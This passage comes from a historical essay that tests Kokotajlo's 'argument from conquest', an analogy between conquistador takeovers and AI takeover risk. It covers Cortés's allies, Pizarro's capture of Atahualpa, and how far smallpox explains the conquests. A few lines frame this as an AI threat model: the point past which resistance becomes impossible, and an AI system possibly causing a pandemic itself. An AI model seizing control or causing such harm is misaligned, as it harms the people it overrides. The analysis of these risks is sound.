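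Cortés, then, did not control most of the people fighting beside him during the war. The best reply to the objection is what happened afterwards. Tlaxcala fared better than most of his other allies. For the rest of the sixteenth century its people claimed semi-autonomy as a recognized "Indian Republic", with some success. They had expected more, because in their experience a victorious ally demanded tribute or deference and left its partners to govern themselves. But Spain intended to rule, and Kokotajlo is right that the Spaniards broke agreements with peoples who had helped them.

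The allies lost control gradually, so the date of their defeat is open to dispute. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, the discussion where Kokotajlo posted his forecasts, a critic denied that Cortés had conquered Mexico. He argued that Cortés and Pizarro had used local allies to destroy young and unpopular empires, and that most people did not come under effective Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo answered that the date that matters is when the "window of opportunity" for resistance closed, not when the Spanish gained full control. In his view, a people has in effect been conquered once it no longer has a realistic chance of removing the invaders, even if the worst consequences take another century. He worried that people might pass such a point with AI before they noticed much harm.

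By that test the Tlaxcalans may have had their chance as late as the autumn of 1521, when about a thousand Spaniards stood in a ruined city among many times their number of armed allies. Taking it would have been hard, because more ships were coming, the epidemic had weakened everyone, and the allies had no common plan for what should replace the Mexica. By the reign of Philip II, the Tlaxcalans were instead putting their case to the king. Diego Muñoz Camargo, the Tlaxcalan historian of mixed ancestry who compiled the *Historia de Tlaxcala*, sailed to Spain and presented a history that portrayed them as loyal from the beginning and left out the weeks in 1519 when they had almost destroyed Cortés.

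## Peru, 1532 to 1572: hostage-taking and the advantage of experience

Peru is a good test of Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors' cunning came from experience, because Francisco Pizarro had spent decades among unfamiliar peoples and the Incas knew almost nothing about Europeans. The Incas also had time to learn, since their last independent ruler held out until 1572.

*Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025), a blog essay based on Kim MacQuarrie's popular history *The Last Days of the Incas*, describes Pizarro's career. He was the illegitimate son of a minor nobleman and never learned to read. He sailed for the Caribbean at 24 and spent the next quarter-century on expeditions around the islands and Central America, killing and enslaving local people. In 1524 he and a partner, Diego de Almagro, formed a company to find a kingdom as rich as Mexico. Their first voyage south from Panama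 failed. On the second, Pizarro reached the Inca port of Tumbes, where he acquired some boys to train as interpreters. He then went to Spain to seek a royal licence to conquer the country.

Pizarro eventually led 168 soldiers into the highlands, 62 of them on horseback, with about a dozen harquebuses and four cannon. Only a few had been professional soldiers in Europe. Many had been sailors, masons or blacksmiths, and had bought their weapons on credit.

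### The Inca Empire and its civil war

The Incas ruled some eight to ten million people between southern Colombia and northern Chile. Lakeman puts the Incas themselves at only about 100,000 and dates most of their conquests to the sixty years before Pizarro arrived. He thinks their main advantage over their neighbours was organization. Their roads, storehouses and compulsory labour service let them supply larger armies. In an interview with World History Encyclopedia, *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)*, MacQuarrie says that most of the Incas' famous techniques, including road building, metalworking and stone cutting, were much older than their empire. The Incas therefore fit Kokotajlo's argument, since they were a small people who took over a large region without inventing much, although it took them generations.

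The Incas usually conquered a state by winning over or removing its leaders, installing a governor and leaving most of the existing administration in place. This made their empire easier for someone else to take over, because its subjects were used to serving distant rulers and many resented the Incas.

The emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, perhaps of smallpox, and two of his sons fought over the succession. Huascar held the capital, Cuzco, while Atahualpa was based in Quito and had most of the experienced troops. Incas expected princes to compete for the throne. According to Herring's *Art and Vision in the Inca Empire*, the rivals seem to have spent much of the conflict recruiting nobles and regional lords before they sent large armies against each other. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals defeated Huascar and captured him near Cuzco. When Pizarro marched inland, Atahualpa had won the war,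 but he was still uncrowned and half the Inca nobility hated him.

### Cajamarca, 16 November 1532

The Spaniards reached the highland town of Cajamarca late on 15 November and found it almost deserted. White tents covered the other side of the valley. The Spaniards estimated that Atahualpa had at least 40,000 soldiers there, and some accounts give twice that number.

Pizarro sent about twenty horsemen to the camp. According to R. Alan Covey's *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (2019), they brought gifts and Pizarro's offer to fight for Atahualpa against his enemies. Atahualpa gave them maize beer, which to the Incas meant that the strangers were his subjects, and promised to visit Pizarro the next day. Meanwhile, the Spaniards in town put their guns on a ceremonial platform in the main square and hid horsemen in the buildings around it. They waited all night and most of the next day,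 and one of them later recalled men wetting themselves in terror.

Atahualpa arrived late in the afternoon on a litter, with a retinue of 5,000 or 6,000. Singing attendants walked ahead of him, clearing stones and grass from the causeway. Some of the retinue carried slings, but his veterans were not with him. Many were still in camp, waiting to join the slow procession.

Scholars give several reasons why Atahualpa came so lightly armed. Covey thinks he was attending a ceremony to confirm that the Spaniards had submitted to him. The geographer Jared Diamond emphasizes poor information in *The Conquest of the Incas*, an extract from his book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). An Inca envoy had spent two days with the Spaniards on their way inland, when they were at their most disorganized. He reported that they were no fighters and that he could tie them all up with 200 men. Macmillan's textbook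 chapter says Atahualpa was planning his own trap and meant to take the Spaniards' horses and best men for his army and kill the rest.

These explanations are compatible, because a ruler who thought the strangers weak could accept their homage one day and dispose of them the next. The story of Atahualpa's trap comes largely from Spaniards, who had an interest in making him look treacherous. If the story is true, he understood deception well but misjudged how soon the Spaniards would act and how much damage 168 men could do.

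Atahualpa found the square empty and sent people into the buildings, where they discovered the hidden Spaniards. Despite this further warning, he stayed, ordered the Spaniards to come out, and demanded compensation for the goods they had stolen and the people they had killed on their march. A friar, Vicente de Valverde, came out with a religious book and an interpreter and called on him to accept Christianity and Spanish authority. When Atahualpa refused, Pizarro gave the signal. The gunners fired, the horsemen charged, and foot soldiers hacked at the litter-bearers until Pizarro could drag Atahualpa away. Herring says the Spaniards killed almost the entire retinue, riding down those who escaped into the fields.

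Atahualpa offered to fill a large room with gold and two more with silver in return for his freedom. The Spaniards held him for more than eight months, during which his men murdered Huascar and Almagro arrived with about 150 more Spaniards. Once they had the treasure, the Spaniards accused Atahualpa of plotting an attack, tried him hastily on little evidence, and strangled him on 26 July 1533. Pizarro immediately chose another Inca prince to replace him. After several battles along the road south, the Spaniards entered Cuzco on 15 November, one day short of a year after the ambush.

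### Why one prisoner was worth so much

Atahualpa's army was still intact on the night of the ambush, and it outnumbered the Spaniards by at least two hundred to one. But his generals took their orders from him, and an attack might have killed him. As long as he thought he could buy his freedom, he had good reason to hold them back. Pizarro let him hold court in Cajamarca and continue to act as ruler, so the Inca state kept functioning and delivered gold to his captors. Herring thinks Pizarro could have expected the capture to paralyse the Inca armies for perhaps a few weeks. The capture gave Pizarro enough time to receive reinforcements by sea.

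The civil war made Atahualpa even more valuable as a prisoner. Huascar's supporters did not want to rescue him, and when the Spaniards killed him, many nobles in Cuzco could regard the Spaniards as useful allies. Covey points out that the Spaniards already knew from coastal lords and Inca messengers that Huascar was the recognized ruler. They did not think they had conquered an empire by seizing a rebel general, but he did command its strongest army.

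Macmillan concludes more broadly that well-organized empires were easier to take over whole than fragmented peoples such as the Maya, whose last independent states survived until the end of the seventeenth century. The Maya had no single ruler whose capture could make all of them stop fighting.

Hostage-taking worked much less well after 1533. By executing Atahualpa after he had paid, the Spaniards had shown that paying a ransom would not save a hostage. Some of his generals kept fighting in the north without an emperor. In Cuzco, Pizarro put Huascar's half-brother Manco on the throne. Manco cooperated at first because he and the Spaniards were both fighting Atahualpa's generals. When that common interest ended, Pizarro's brother Hernando imprisoned him on suspicion of planning a revolt. According to *Manco Inca Yupanqui*, an entry in the Real Academia de la Historia's biographical dictionary,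 Manco promised Hernando a fabulous treasure if he could leave the city to dig it up. Hernando let him go, and Manco raised an army. In 1539 the Spaniards captured Manco's wife, Cura Ocllo, but he would not surrender to save her, and they killed her.

### What Pizarro had learned, and from whom

Diamond writes that Pizarro explicitly modelled the ambush on Cortés's strategy, and Lakeman says Pizarro planned to use the conquest of Mexico as a playbook. Pizarro certainly knew about that conquest. He and Cortés were distant cousins, and Kokotajlo found in Prescott's history that they had talked before Pizarro sailed.

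Pizarro didn't need to learn hostage-taking from Cortés, though. Herring writes that European slavers and bush fighters in the Americas had for decades used the trick of inviting people to a parley and then attacking them by surprise, and Pizarro had been one of these men since long before Cortés went to Mexico. Covey traces the custom further back, to the knights of medieval Spain, who captured noblemen for ransom and whose exploits Pizarro's men knew from ballads. It had also worked recently in Europe, where Spanish forces captured King Francis I of France at Pavia in 1525 and Pope Clement VII surrendered to Habsburg soldiers two years later.

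Pizarro probably learned from Cortés that taking a ruler hostage, which had worked with village chiefs, could also work with an emperor. He captured Atahualpa on his second day in Cajamarca. If Townsend is right that Cortés arrested Moctezuma months later than he claimed, Pizarro may have been following an example that Cortés had partly made up. In the actual Mexican campaign, Cortés had the Tlaxcalans' support before he met Moctezuma, whereas Pizarro found most of his allies after capturing Atahualpa.

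The Incas had no comparable experience. In 1510 the Spaniards began conquering Panama, only about 600 miles from the empire's northern border, yet Diamond finds no sign that the Incas knew Spaniards existed before Pizarro's first landing in 1527. They also did not know what had happened to the Mexica.

This supports Kokotajlo's claim that experience was an advantage, and clarifies what kind of experience it was. Pizarro knew little about the Incas beyond what he had learned by questioning people on the coast, but he had a method for unfamiliar places, which was to find the ruler, get close to him under a promise of friendship, seize him, and rule through him. Even so, experienced men did not reliably succeed. Pizarro's first voyage had failed, and on the second most of his men went back to Panama before he reached Tumbes. Covey notes that all but one of the clergy on Pizarro's third expedition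 had died or gone back to Panama in protest at his leadership, and calls the ambush an unlikely success.

### Diamond on writing and memory

Diamond attributes this difference in experience partly to writing. Europeans could read about distant civilizations and thousands of years of their own history, including many invasions and betrayals that nobody then alive had witnessed. The Incas recorded numbers on knotted cords but had no writing, so Atahualpa, who had never met an invader from overseas, could not read about one either. Diamond acknowledges that Pizarro was illiterate, but argues that he belonged to a literate tradition and benefited from what others had read.

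In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader objected that Pizarro could have learned everything important by word of mouth, because he was in the Americas when Cortés conquered Mexico only about a decade earlier. The reader also argued that Cortés had seized the Mexica ruler even though the Mexica had writing, and that writing hadn't made European monarchs immune to ambush or kidnapping. The reader added that the Incas didn't need books to understand deception, because they had just fought a civil war in which princes intrigued against one another.

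The first objection seems the most damaging to Diamond's account of Cajamarca. Writing is most useful when knowledge has to outlast the people who acquired it or travel further than they do, and neither was necessary here. The captures of Francis I and Clement VII are less conclusive, because both men were captured in open war rather than at a friendly meeting. Diamond may still be right that writing made European societies better informed over centuries. But the immediate difference between Pizarro and Atahualpa was that Spaniards had sailed between the Caribbean, Mexico, Panama and Peru, while no traveller had brought the Incas a warning. Atahualpa might have gained more from meeting one refugee from Panama than from having written records.

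### Steel, horses and small groups of men

The military historian John Guilmartin gives a different explanation in "The Cutting Edge", his chapter in Andrien and Adorno's *Transatlantic encounters* (1991). He emphasizes Spanish steel, horses and the ability of small groups of men to fight together. The chapter covers 1532 to 1539, including several years when the Incas knew what the Spaniards were capable of. Even if a trick explains how Pizarro survived one afternoon, it can't explain how a few hundred men then marched the length of the Peruvian highlands and held the Inca capital against an enemy who no longer trusted them.

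Even Diamond gives guns only a minor role, because Pizarro had few and they were slow to load. He thinks swords, lances and daggers mattered far more. Inca clubs could wound a Spaniard in a steel helmet and mail but seldom killed him, while quilted Inca armour did little to stop a steel blade. Inca armies could also fight from a distance. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, summarizes an account by the seventeenth-century chronicler Bernabé Cobo in which slingers opened the battle, followed by archers and then lancers, before the soldiers closed in with maces and small hatchets. Against the Spaniards, this meant ending in close combat, where the Spaniards were strongest.

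Horsemen could also break up a formation before it came close, pursue it when it fled, and arrive before news of their approach. A crowd could surround a lone rider and pull him down, but riders who kept together could protect one another's backs, rescue a fallen man and charge again. Those of Pizarro's men who had served on earlier expeditions had practised these tactics, though most of his men had not learned them in a regular army. The advantage of tactics is therefore hard to separate from that of experience.

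The events at Cajamarca don't show whether weapons or cunning mattered more. Covey objects to calling it a battle, because the Spaniards broke off a negotiation to massacre people who had come for a ceremony. It is therefore weak evidence of how Spanish weapons fared against Inca soldiers. But the 168 Spaniards could hardly have carried out their plan with clubs, and without a plan they would have faced Atahualpa's whole army, even with steel weapons. The war of 1536 is a better comparison, because by then the Incas were no longer naive about Spanish intentions but still had very few horses and little steel.

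### Manco Inca's war

After escaping from Cuzco, Manco planned to destroy the Spaniards everywhere at once. In a speech that HistoryNet reproduces, he told his commanders that he would attack Cuzco while his general Quizo Yupanqui attacked Pizarro in Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast, and that together they would "finish them off to the last man". The siege of Cuzco began in the spring of 1536. About 190 Spaniards, some 80 of them with horses, faced an army that contemporaries put at 100,000 or more. Manco's men set fire to the thatched roofs with red-hot sling stones and captured Sacsahuaman, the fortress above the city.

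The Incas had learned a great deal since 1532. They dug pits to trip the horses and threw weighted cords around the animals' legs. Above all, they had learned to choose their ground. When Pizarro sent help from Lima, Quizo waited until the columns entered narrow mountain gorges, then blocked the way and rolled boulders down on them. He destroyed a column of 70 horsemen under Gonzalo de Tapia this way, and then a force of about 60 men, mostly on foot, under Diego Pizarro. Weapons and Warfare describes the second force as a punitive expedition sent to the central highlands at the first hint of trouble. A third party of about 30 did little better. Together the three columns had nearly as many men as Francisco Pizarro had brought to Cajamarca, and very few came back.

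Quizo then marched on Lima. Manco had planned for the attack to begin on the same day as the siege of Cuzco, but it came months later, and Quizo had to fight on the coastal plain. He first occupied the hills around the city, where the Spanish horses could not easily reach him. When he led his men down into the streets, cavalry armed with lances charged and killed him and many of his officers, and his army withdrew. Un Pisco con Basadre's *Manco Inca and the Resistance (September of 1536)* (2010), a post on a Peruvian blog, also attributes the defeat to the help that the Spaniards received from other native peoples.

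At Cuzco, too, the Spaniards held out largely because of their horses. Cartwright (2022), in *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*, calls the cavalry "all but invincible" and says the city held until reinforcements arrived from across the Americas. The Spaniards recaptured Sacsahuaman, though Pizarro's brother Juan died in the assault. Manco could not keep his army together indefinitely, because most of his soldiers were farmers who had to go home to plant their crops. When Hernando Pizarro attacked him at Ollantaytambo, north-west of the city, Manco flooded the plain to slow the horses and drove the Spaniards off. He had begun to ride a horse himself, and his men used captured Spanish weapons. But he couldn't breed enough horses or make steel, and he had no time to train the kind of massed pikemen that stopped cavalry in Europe. Almagro's army returned from an expedition to Chile in 1537, and Manco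 retreated into the mountains.

The Spaniards also depended on Andean peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Incas. The Cañari, from what is now southern Ecuador, had sided with Huascar in the civil war, and Atahualpa had massacred many of them for it. They joined the Spaniards early and fought alongside them at Cuzco. The Huanca, whose homeland lay on the road between Cuzco and Lima, gave the Spaniards soldiers, porters and food. They recorded these contributions on knotted cords, and decades later their leaders used the records to claim rewards in a Spanish court. Both peoples had good reason to fear the return of the Inca empire if Manco won. Some Inca nobles also stayed with the Spaniards, including Manco's half-brother Paullu, whom the Spaniards crowned in Manco's place.

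This makes it difficult to judge how effective the weapons were from the result of the siege. On level ground, horses let small groups of Spaniards break up attacks by forces many times their size, as we would expect from Guilmartin's account. But the horsemen needed food, and people to guard their camps, carry supplies and warn them of attacks. Spaniards with much the same equipment died in large numbers in the gorges, where they had less room to use it.

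### How long the surprise lasted

Manco settled in Vilcabamba, a region of steep, forested valleys north-west of Cuzco where horses were of little use. He and his successors ruled an independent state there for 35 years, protected by the terrain and by civil wars that soon broke out among the Spaniards. Almagro fought the Pizarros over Cuzco, and Hernando Pizarro had him executed. Afterwards, royal officials spent years trying to buy the Incas out with estates and pensions. Manco had seen more Spanish treachery than any other Inca ruler, but in the 1540s he was killed by Spanish refugees whom he had sheltered from their enemies and had reason to think needed him. In 1572 a new viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, sent an army with Cañari auxiliaries into Vilcabamba. It captured the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, and Toledo had him beheaded in Cuzco. By then, Herring notes, the loyalties of the Inca nobility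 were divided between their own dynasty and the Spanish crown.

Some of the Spaniards' advantages lasted much longer than others. An imported technique can remain an advantage long after it stops being a surprise. The Spaniards' greatest surprise was to attack a ruler who had come to meet them in peace, and this worked on such a scale only once in Peru. The Incas took longer to learn how to fight horsemen. They caught some of Pizarro's riders on a steep hillside near Cuzco in November 1533 and killed several, and by 1536 they could destroy whole columns in the mountains. On flat ground, the Spaniards were still winning after four years of war, because the Incas understood the danger of cavalry but lacked the means to copy or stop it.

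The Spaniards' gains from the surprise also mattered more than how long it lasted. In the first year they used it to collect a fortune, bring in reinforcements, enter Cuzco and find allies among Atahualpa's enemies. If the Incas had fought them in 1532 as they did in 1536, Quizo could have met the 168 men in the passes below Cajamarca, when Pizarro had no Andean army to help him and no second Spanish city from which to call for reinforcements.

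## How much of the American conquests was due to disease

Europeans brought new diseases to the Americas, and many people think these diseases contributed more to the conquest of Mexico and Peru than Cortés or Pizarro did. The website for PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* gives a strong version of this explanation. It describes Indigenous Americans as "effectively doomed" once Europeans arrived, because they had never experienced smallpox, measles or flu, and estimates that these diseases killed 90 per cent of them. According to the website, smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, spread across the continent ahead of the Spaniards, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived.

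If this is right, the conquests show very little about how much weapons, cunning or organization mattered, because almost any determined group that could survive the epidemics might have taken over what was left.

### The exchange between Barnett and Kokotajlo

Matthew Barnett raised this objection with Kokotajlo soon after the essay appeared. He cited Charles Mann's *1493*, Alfred Crosby's *The Columbian Exchange* and Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, and understood historians to agree that the conquests had relatively little to do with technology or strategy. He also pointed to Africa, most of which Europeans did not conquer until the late nineteenth century. He argued that many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas but had long lived with Old World diseases, and that Europeans could not campaign there until they had quinine against malaria.

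Kokotajlo answered that most of the people on both sides in Mexico were Indigenous, so smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Cortés had also won over the Tlaxcalans and taken Moctezuma hostage before the disease reached them. Kokotajlo had already noted in the essay that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success. He thought Africa also supported his view, because if fever had kept Europeans out, their weapons and experience had not failed there. Barnett was unimpressed by the Portuguese example, because Albuquerque had taken trading ports rather than an empire like the one Cortés took.

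Kokotajlo argued that even if disease had destroyed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, a small force would have conquered a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times, which would still be astonishing. Barnett replied that power does not shrink in proportion to population, because a state that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command. He could imagine an Inca expedition capturing Madrid if 90 per cent of Spaniards had died. Another participant suggested that Barnett must think such a loss reduces a state's power by 99.9 per cent or more, and Barnett said this described his position fairly well.

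These assumptions lead to very different results. If power falls by 90 per cent, an opponent 10,000 times as strong as the invader is still 1,000 times as strong. If it falls by 99.9 per cent, the opponent is only ten times as strong. Kokotajlo would have expected the Spaniards to beat an opponent of about that strength, judging by their assets alone, so on Barnett's assumption disease could explain everything surprising about the conquests.

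Barnett argued that an outside enemy tends to unite people, whereas an epidemic divides them. People who do not understand contagion may blame one another for the disease, and many survivors are too weak to fight or farm. He contrasted this with the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, which killed up to 90 per cent of Paraguay's men but left the survivors certain who was responsible. Kokotajlo, who admitted that he had not studied the period, thought the Black Death had killed a comparable share of Europeans without letting small bands of adventurers take over their governments. His comparison leaves out an important difference, because the plague also struck Europe's neighbours, and no outsiders immune to it were waiting to invade.

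Kokotajlo then added his caveat about chaos and disruption. He thought it barely weakened his argument, since civil wars and unrest are common, and an AI system might even cause a pandemic itself. Barnett considered it a serious problem for the argument. He accepted that a small group with few advantages can sometimes take over a large area, but denied that a small advantage is often enough by itself. He argued that if a society has to be in complete disarray first, we should study whatever causes the disarray.

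Kokotajlo said the main point in dispute was whether, without the disease, the Spaniards would have found so many people willing to join or obey them. He predicted that history books would mostly explain the alliances by other motives, such as hatred of Tenochtitlan. After reading three such books, he withdrew the caveat.

### Smallpox in Mexico in 1520

Smallpox reached the Mexican mainland with the Spaniards who had come to arrest Cortés. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, uses the earliest documents to trace its spread. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a royal judge who sailed with the expedition, wrote to the king in August 1520 that Indigenous Cubans travelling with Spaniards had taken the disease to the island of Cozumel, where he found very few people left. The expedition then brought it to the coast near Veracruz. Many chroniclers instead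 blamed a single African slave, but historians agree on when the disease arrived.

| Date | The war | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1519 | Tlaxcala allies with Cortés, who enters Tenochtitlan | Not yet in Mexico |
| April–May 1520 | A second Spanish expedition lands | Breaks out on the coast |
| Summer 1520 | The Mexica drive the Spaniards out, and Tlaxcala shelters them | Spreads slowly inland |
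| September–December 1520 | Cortés prepares to return | Reaches Tenochtitlan and lasts about sixty days |
| January 1521 | Cortés re-enters the valley | Many warriors are still recovering |

Kokotajlo was right that Cortés won his most important ally, Tlaxcala, without help from smallpox. Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan ruler who argued for standing by the Spaniards, was still alive in the summer of 1520 and died of smallpox only after his people had committed themselves. But the timing also weakens Kokotajlo's case. The Spaniards had tried to control Tenochtitlan before the epidemic reached it and failed, losing hundreds of men. They took the city only after smallpox had spread through it.

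Besides killing soldiers, smallpox helped Cortés by killing rulers and weakening warriors who survived. Cuitlahuac, the Mexica ruler who had driven him out, was rallying other cities against him when he died of the disease after about eighty days in power. New rulers in Tenochtitlan usually raided subject towns to make sure of their loyalty. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do this, and Cortés won over many of the towns one by one. So many local lords died that, according to Cortés, their people asked him to choose the next ones. Díaz remembered entering Texcoco unopposed in January 1521, partly because its warriors were still too weak to fight.

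This is the kind of damage to leadership that Barnett had in mind, but it was far from total. Cuauhtémoc then held Tenochtitlan through a siege of about ninety days, which he could hardly have done if nobody had obeyed his orders.

### A mild outbreak or a catastrophe

The historian Francis Brooks argued that the epidemic was only "a mild attack of smallpox, such as occurred in contemporary Europe". He compared five accounts, by Cortés, his secretary Francisco López de Gómara, Díaz, and the Franciscan friars Motolinía and Sahagún. He concluded that the stories of mass death came from Motolinía, who had modelled his history on the ten plagues of Egypt, and that later writers had followed him. He also found no evidence that Cuitlahuac had died of smallpox.

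If Brooks was right, Barnett's objection fails for Mexico. McCaa was at first somewhat sympathetic to Brooks's thesis, but he rejected most of it after reading more widely in Spanish and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and their neighbours.

Two people had described the epidemic before Motolinía arrived in Mexico in 1524. Vázquez de Ayllón wrote that smallpox had done great harm there. Cortés, in a letter of 1522, compared it to smallpox in the Caribbean islands, where the Indigenous population had almost disappeared. The chronicler Peter Martyr, who died in Spain in 1526, had already recorded that smallpox killed Cuitlahuac, and several Nahuatl annals record the same.

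McCaa also argues that Brooks relied on a corrupt text. Someone, probably in Spain, carelessly abridged Motolinía's *Memoriales* to produce the *Historia* attributed to him. Motolinía had written that half the people died in some provinces and somewhat fewer in others. The abridger changed this to more than half in most provinces, and cut a passage explaining how Mexico's plagues differed from Egypt's.

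The Nahuatl annals are harder to dismiss as copies of a friar's work. Their writers left out ordinary outbreaks. The annals of Cuauhtitlan, for example, mention only two epidemics in the century before the Spaniards came, and both lasted for years. Yet several annals treat smallpox as the main event of 1520, and those of Tecamachalco omit the Spanish invasion. The surviving copy of the Tecamachalco annals dates from the 1590s, however, so even that record is not testimony from the time.

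McCaa also explains why smallpox killed more people in Mexico than in Spain. Nearly all Spaniards caught it as children, so in an outbreak most adults were immune and could nurse the sick. In Mexico, adults and children fell ill together. The Nahua elders who helped Sahagún with his history recalled that many people starved because nobody could look after them. McCaa compares two Hopi communities during an epidemic in Arizona in 1898–99. In one, 421 infected people accepted nursing and 24 of them died, about 6 per cent. In the other, which was half as large and refused nursing, 163 people died, about 74 per cent. The communities may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is so wide that it is easy to believe a lack of nursing made smallpox much deadlier in Mexico than in Spain.

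McCaa thinks that smallpox killed between a tenth and a half of the population in 1520, perhaps near the middle of that range, and that nobody can be more exact. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who had fought under Cortés, put the deaths at more than a quarter and said that they hastened the end of the war. He was claiming a reward for his own part in the siege, so he had good reason to play down the help he had received. PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* says that Tenochtitlan lost 40 per cent of its people in a year, which is within McCaa's range but more precise than the evidence allows.

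We should be more cautious about the claim that smallpox wiped out the leadership. Motolinía wrote that it killed mainly the poor and the young, and that the siege killed the lords. The annals name many rulers who died of smallpox, but they were written to record rulers. They show that the disease killed some rulers at a bad time, but not that it struck the powerful harder than anyone else.

### The epidemics of 1545 and 1576

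Central Mexico lost nothing like 90 per cent of its population before Tenochtitlan fell, though much of Barnett and Kokotajlo's argument was about a loss of that size. The very high figures are for the whole sixteenth century. Estimates of Mexico's population in 1519 run from 4.5 million to 30 million, but McCaa says most of the scholars who made them agree that the population fell by more than half by the end of the century. He thinks it probably fell by more than three-quarters.

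Two later epidemics, which began in 1545 and 1576, account for much of this. McCaa thinks each probably had a higher death rate than the smallpox of 1520, although the Tlaxcalan historian Muñoz Camargo judged the 1520 epidemic the worst. Sahagún claimed to have buried 10,000 people in Tlatelolco during the epidemic of 1545, when Spaniards had ruled central Mexico for 24 years.

A series of epidemics can kill most of a population even if the first is moderate. If three epidemics kill 30, 50 and 40 per cent of the people alive when each begins, and the population does not recover in between, only 21 per cent of the original number remain (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21). But 70 per cent survive the first epidemic, the only one that could have affected Cortés's war.

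The later epidemics may not have been smallpox, either. The Mexican epidemiologist Rodolfo Acuña-Soto says in Discover's *Megadeath in Mexico* that the symptoms do not fit. According to the John Locke Foundation's *New research suggests colonization might not have been the reason*, he investigated whether rats native to Mexico had spread the disease. In 2018 Åshild Vågene and colleagues reported DNA evidence for a different cause, a strain of the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* that causes a typhoid-like fever. They found it in the teeth of ten people from a cemetery in Oaxaca used during the 1545 epidemic. Their method could not detect the kind of virus that causes most haemorrhagic fevers, so they could not rule out a second disease, and one cemetery cannot show what killed people elsewhere.

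The conquest itself may have made these epidemics worse. The historian David S. Jones objects to the common claim that Indigenous Americans had "no immunity", because it treats several different explanations as one. They may have lacked protective genes or the antibodies that Europeans acquired in childhood, or hunger, exhaustion and stress under colonial rule may have weakened them. If colonial rule weakened them, many of the deaths in 1545 and 1576 were partly a result of Spanish control. Colonial rule can explain much less about the epidemic of 1520, when smallpox struck a city that had just expelled the Spaniards.

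### What killed Huayna Capac

In the usual account of Peru, smallpox spread overland from the Spanish settlements to the north, killed both Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and so caused the civil war. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993), a British Academy paper, describes the arrival of smallpox in the Andes before Pizarro as a well-documented case of a disease travelling ahead of the invaders.

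McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, disagree, calling the documentary evidence for any smallpox epidemic in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". In Mexico, Spaniards saw the first outbreak and local annalists recorded it. For Peru, historians must rely almost entirely on short passages in chronicles, few of which say clearly that smallpox killed the emperor.

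The chroniclers disagree about how Huayna Capac died. Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa wrote that he caught a fever, and added that others called it smallpox or measles. Garcilaso de la Vega wrote that he fell ill with chills after bathing in a lake. According to a chronicle quoted in *Ao germe o que é do germe* (Martínez Castilla, 2020), he died of measles and smallpox after hiding inside a rock for fear of death. Several other chroniclers name smallpox. But those who wrote after 1558 knew smallpox from their own time, and may have assumed that the earlier epidemic was the same disease.

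DNA has not settled whether smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did. Researchers recently found smallpox in the remains of two mummified people from northern Chile, which CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* calls definitive proof of the disease among people of the Inca Empire at the start of Spanish colonization. But Archaeology's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe* (2026) dates the remains to between 1492 and 1631, so the two people could have died before Pizarro landed or nearly a century after he took Cuzco.

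Pizarro's success may not have depended on what killed Huayna Capac. The Incas expected princes to compete for the throne, so the emperor's death from an ordinary fever could have started the same civil war. An epidemic would, however, help explain why he and his heir died so close together.

Disease would matter much more if it had already killed most of the population when Pizarro arrived. Barnett cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas within a few years. But historians cannot be sure that there was a smallpox epidemic at all before 1558, so the estimate is little better than a guess. Atahualpa still had a large army at Cajamarca, and its chain of command was intact enough for Pizarro to rely on once he held the emperor. Barnett's explanation therefore fits Peru badly.

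### Whether the conquests needed disease

Disease alone was not enough for the Spaniards to conquer states. Vázquez de Ayllón found that smallpox had nearly emptied Cozumel, an island off the Maya lands of Yucatán, by 1520, yet the last Maya states stayed independent until the end of the seventeenth century. We cannot infer from an epidemic on one island how many people died inland, but the Maya were within reach of European disease.

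In Mexico, smallpox did little to change the balance of numbers between the two sides because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, many of the warriors it killed would have fought for Cortés. If it killed 30 per cent of the people on both sides and Cortés had 100,000 allies at the siege, then without it he might have had about 143,000, facing an enemy larger in the same proportion.

Smallpox probably helped Cortés most in the autumn of 1520. He had lost much of his army and was still rebuilding, while the Mexica had a capable ruler, Cuitlahuac, who was gathering allies. If Cuitlahuac had lived and his soldiers had stayed healthy, he could have put pressure on Tlaxcala or secured the subject towns before the Spanish brigantines were ready. Instead, smallpox disabled his city for about sixty days and killed him. Most of the Spaniards had presumably had the disease as children and could keep working.

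Nobody knows how likely Cortés would have been to win without this help. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo put his chances at more than one in ten and possibly more than one in two. Townsend's later date for Moctezuma's arrest makes even the lower figure less secure. Restall thinks that expeditions like these would probably have failed without disease. That is plausible for Mexico, where the margin was so narrow that losing any one advantage might have ruined Cortés, but it is much harder to defend for Peru, unless "disease" means only whatever killed Huayna Capac. Spain could also have sent other expeditions after a defeat, but their success would be little evidence of what a small party can do.

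Kokotajlo should therefore have kept some version of his caveat. He was right that much of the Spanish success in Mexico had causes other than smallpox. But the argument from conquest attributes whatever the weapons cannot explain to diplomacy, organization and experience, and in Mexico some of it was due to smallpox, which Cortés's Spanish enemies had brought ashore by accident.

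## The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean: success with a small technical lead

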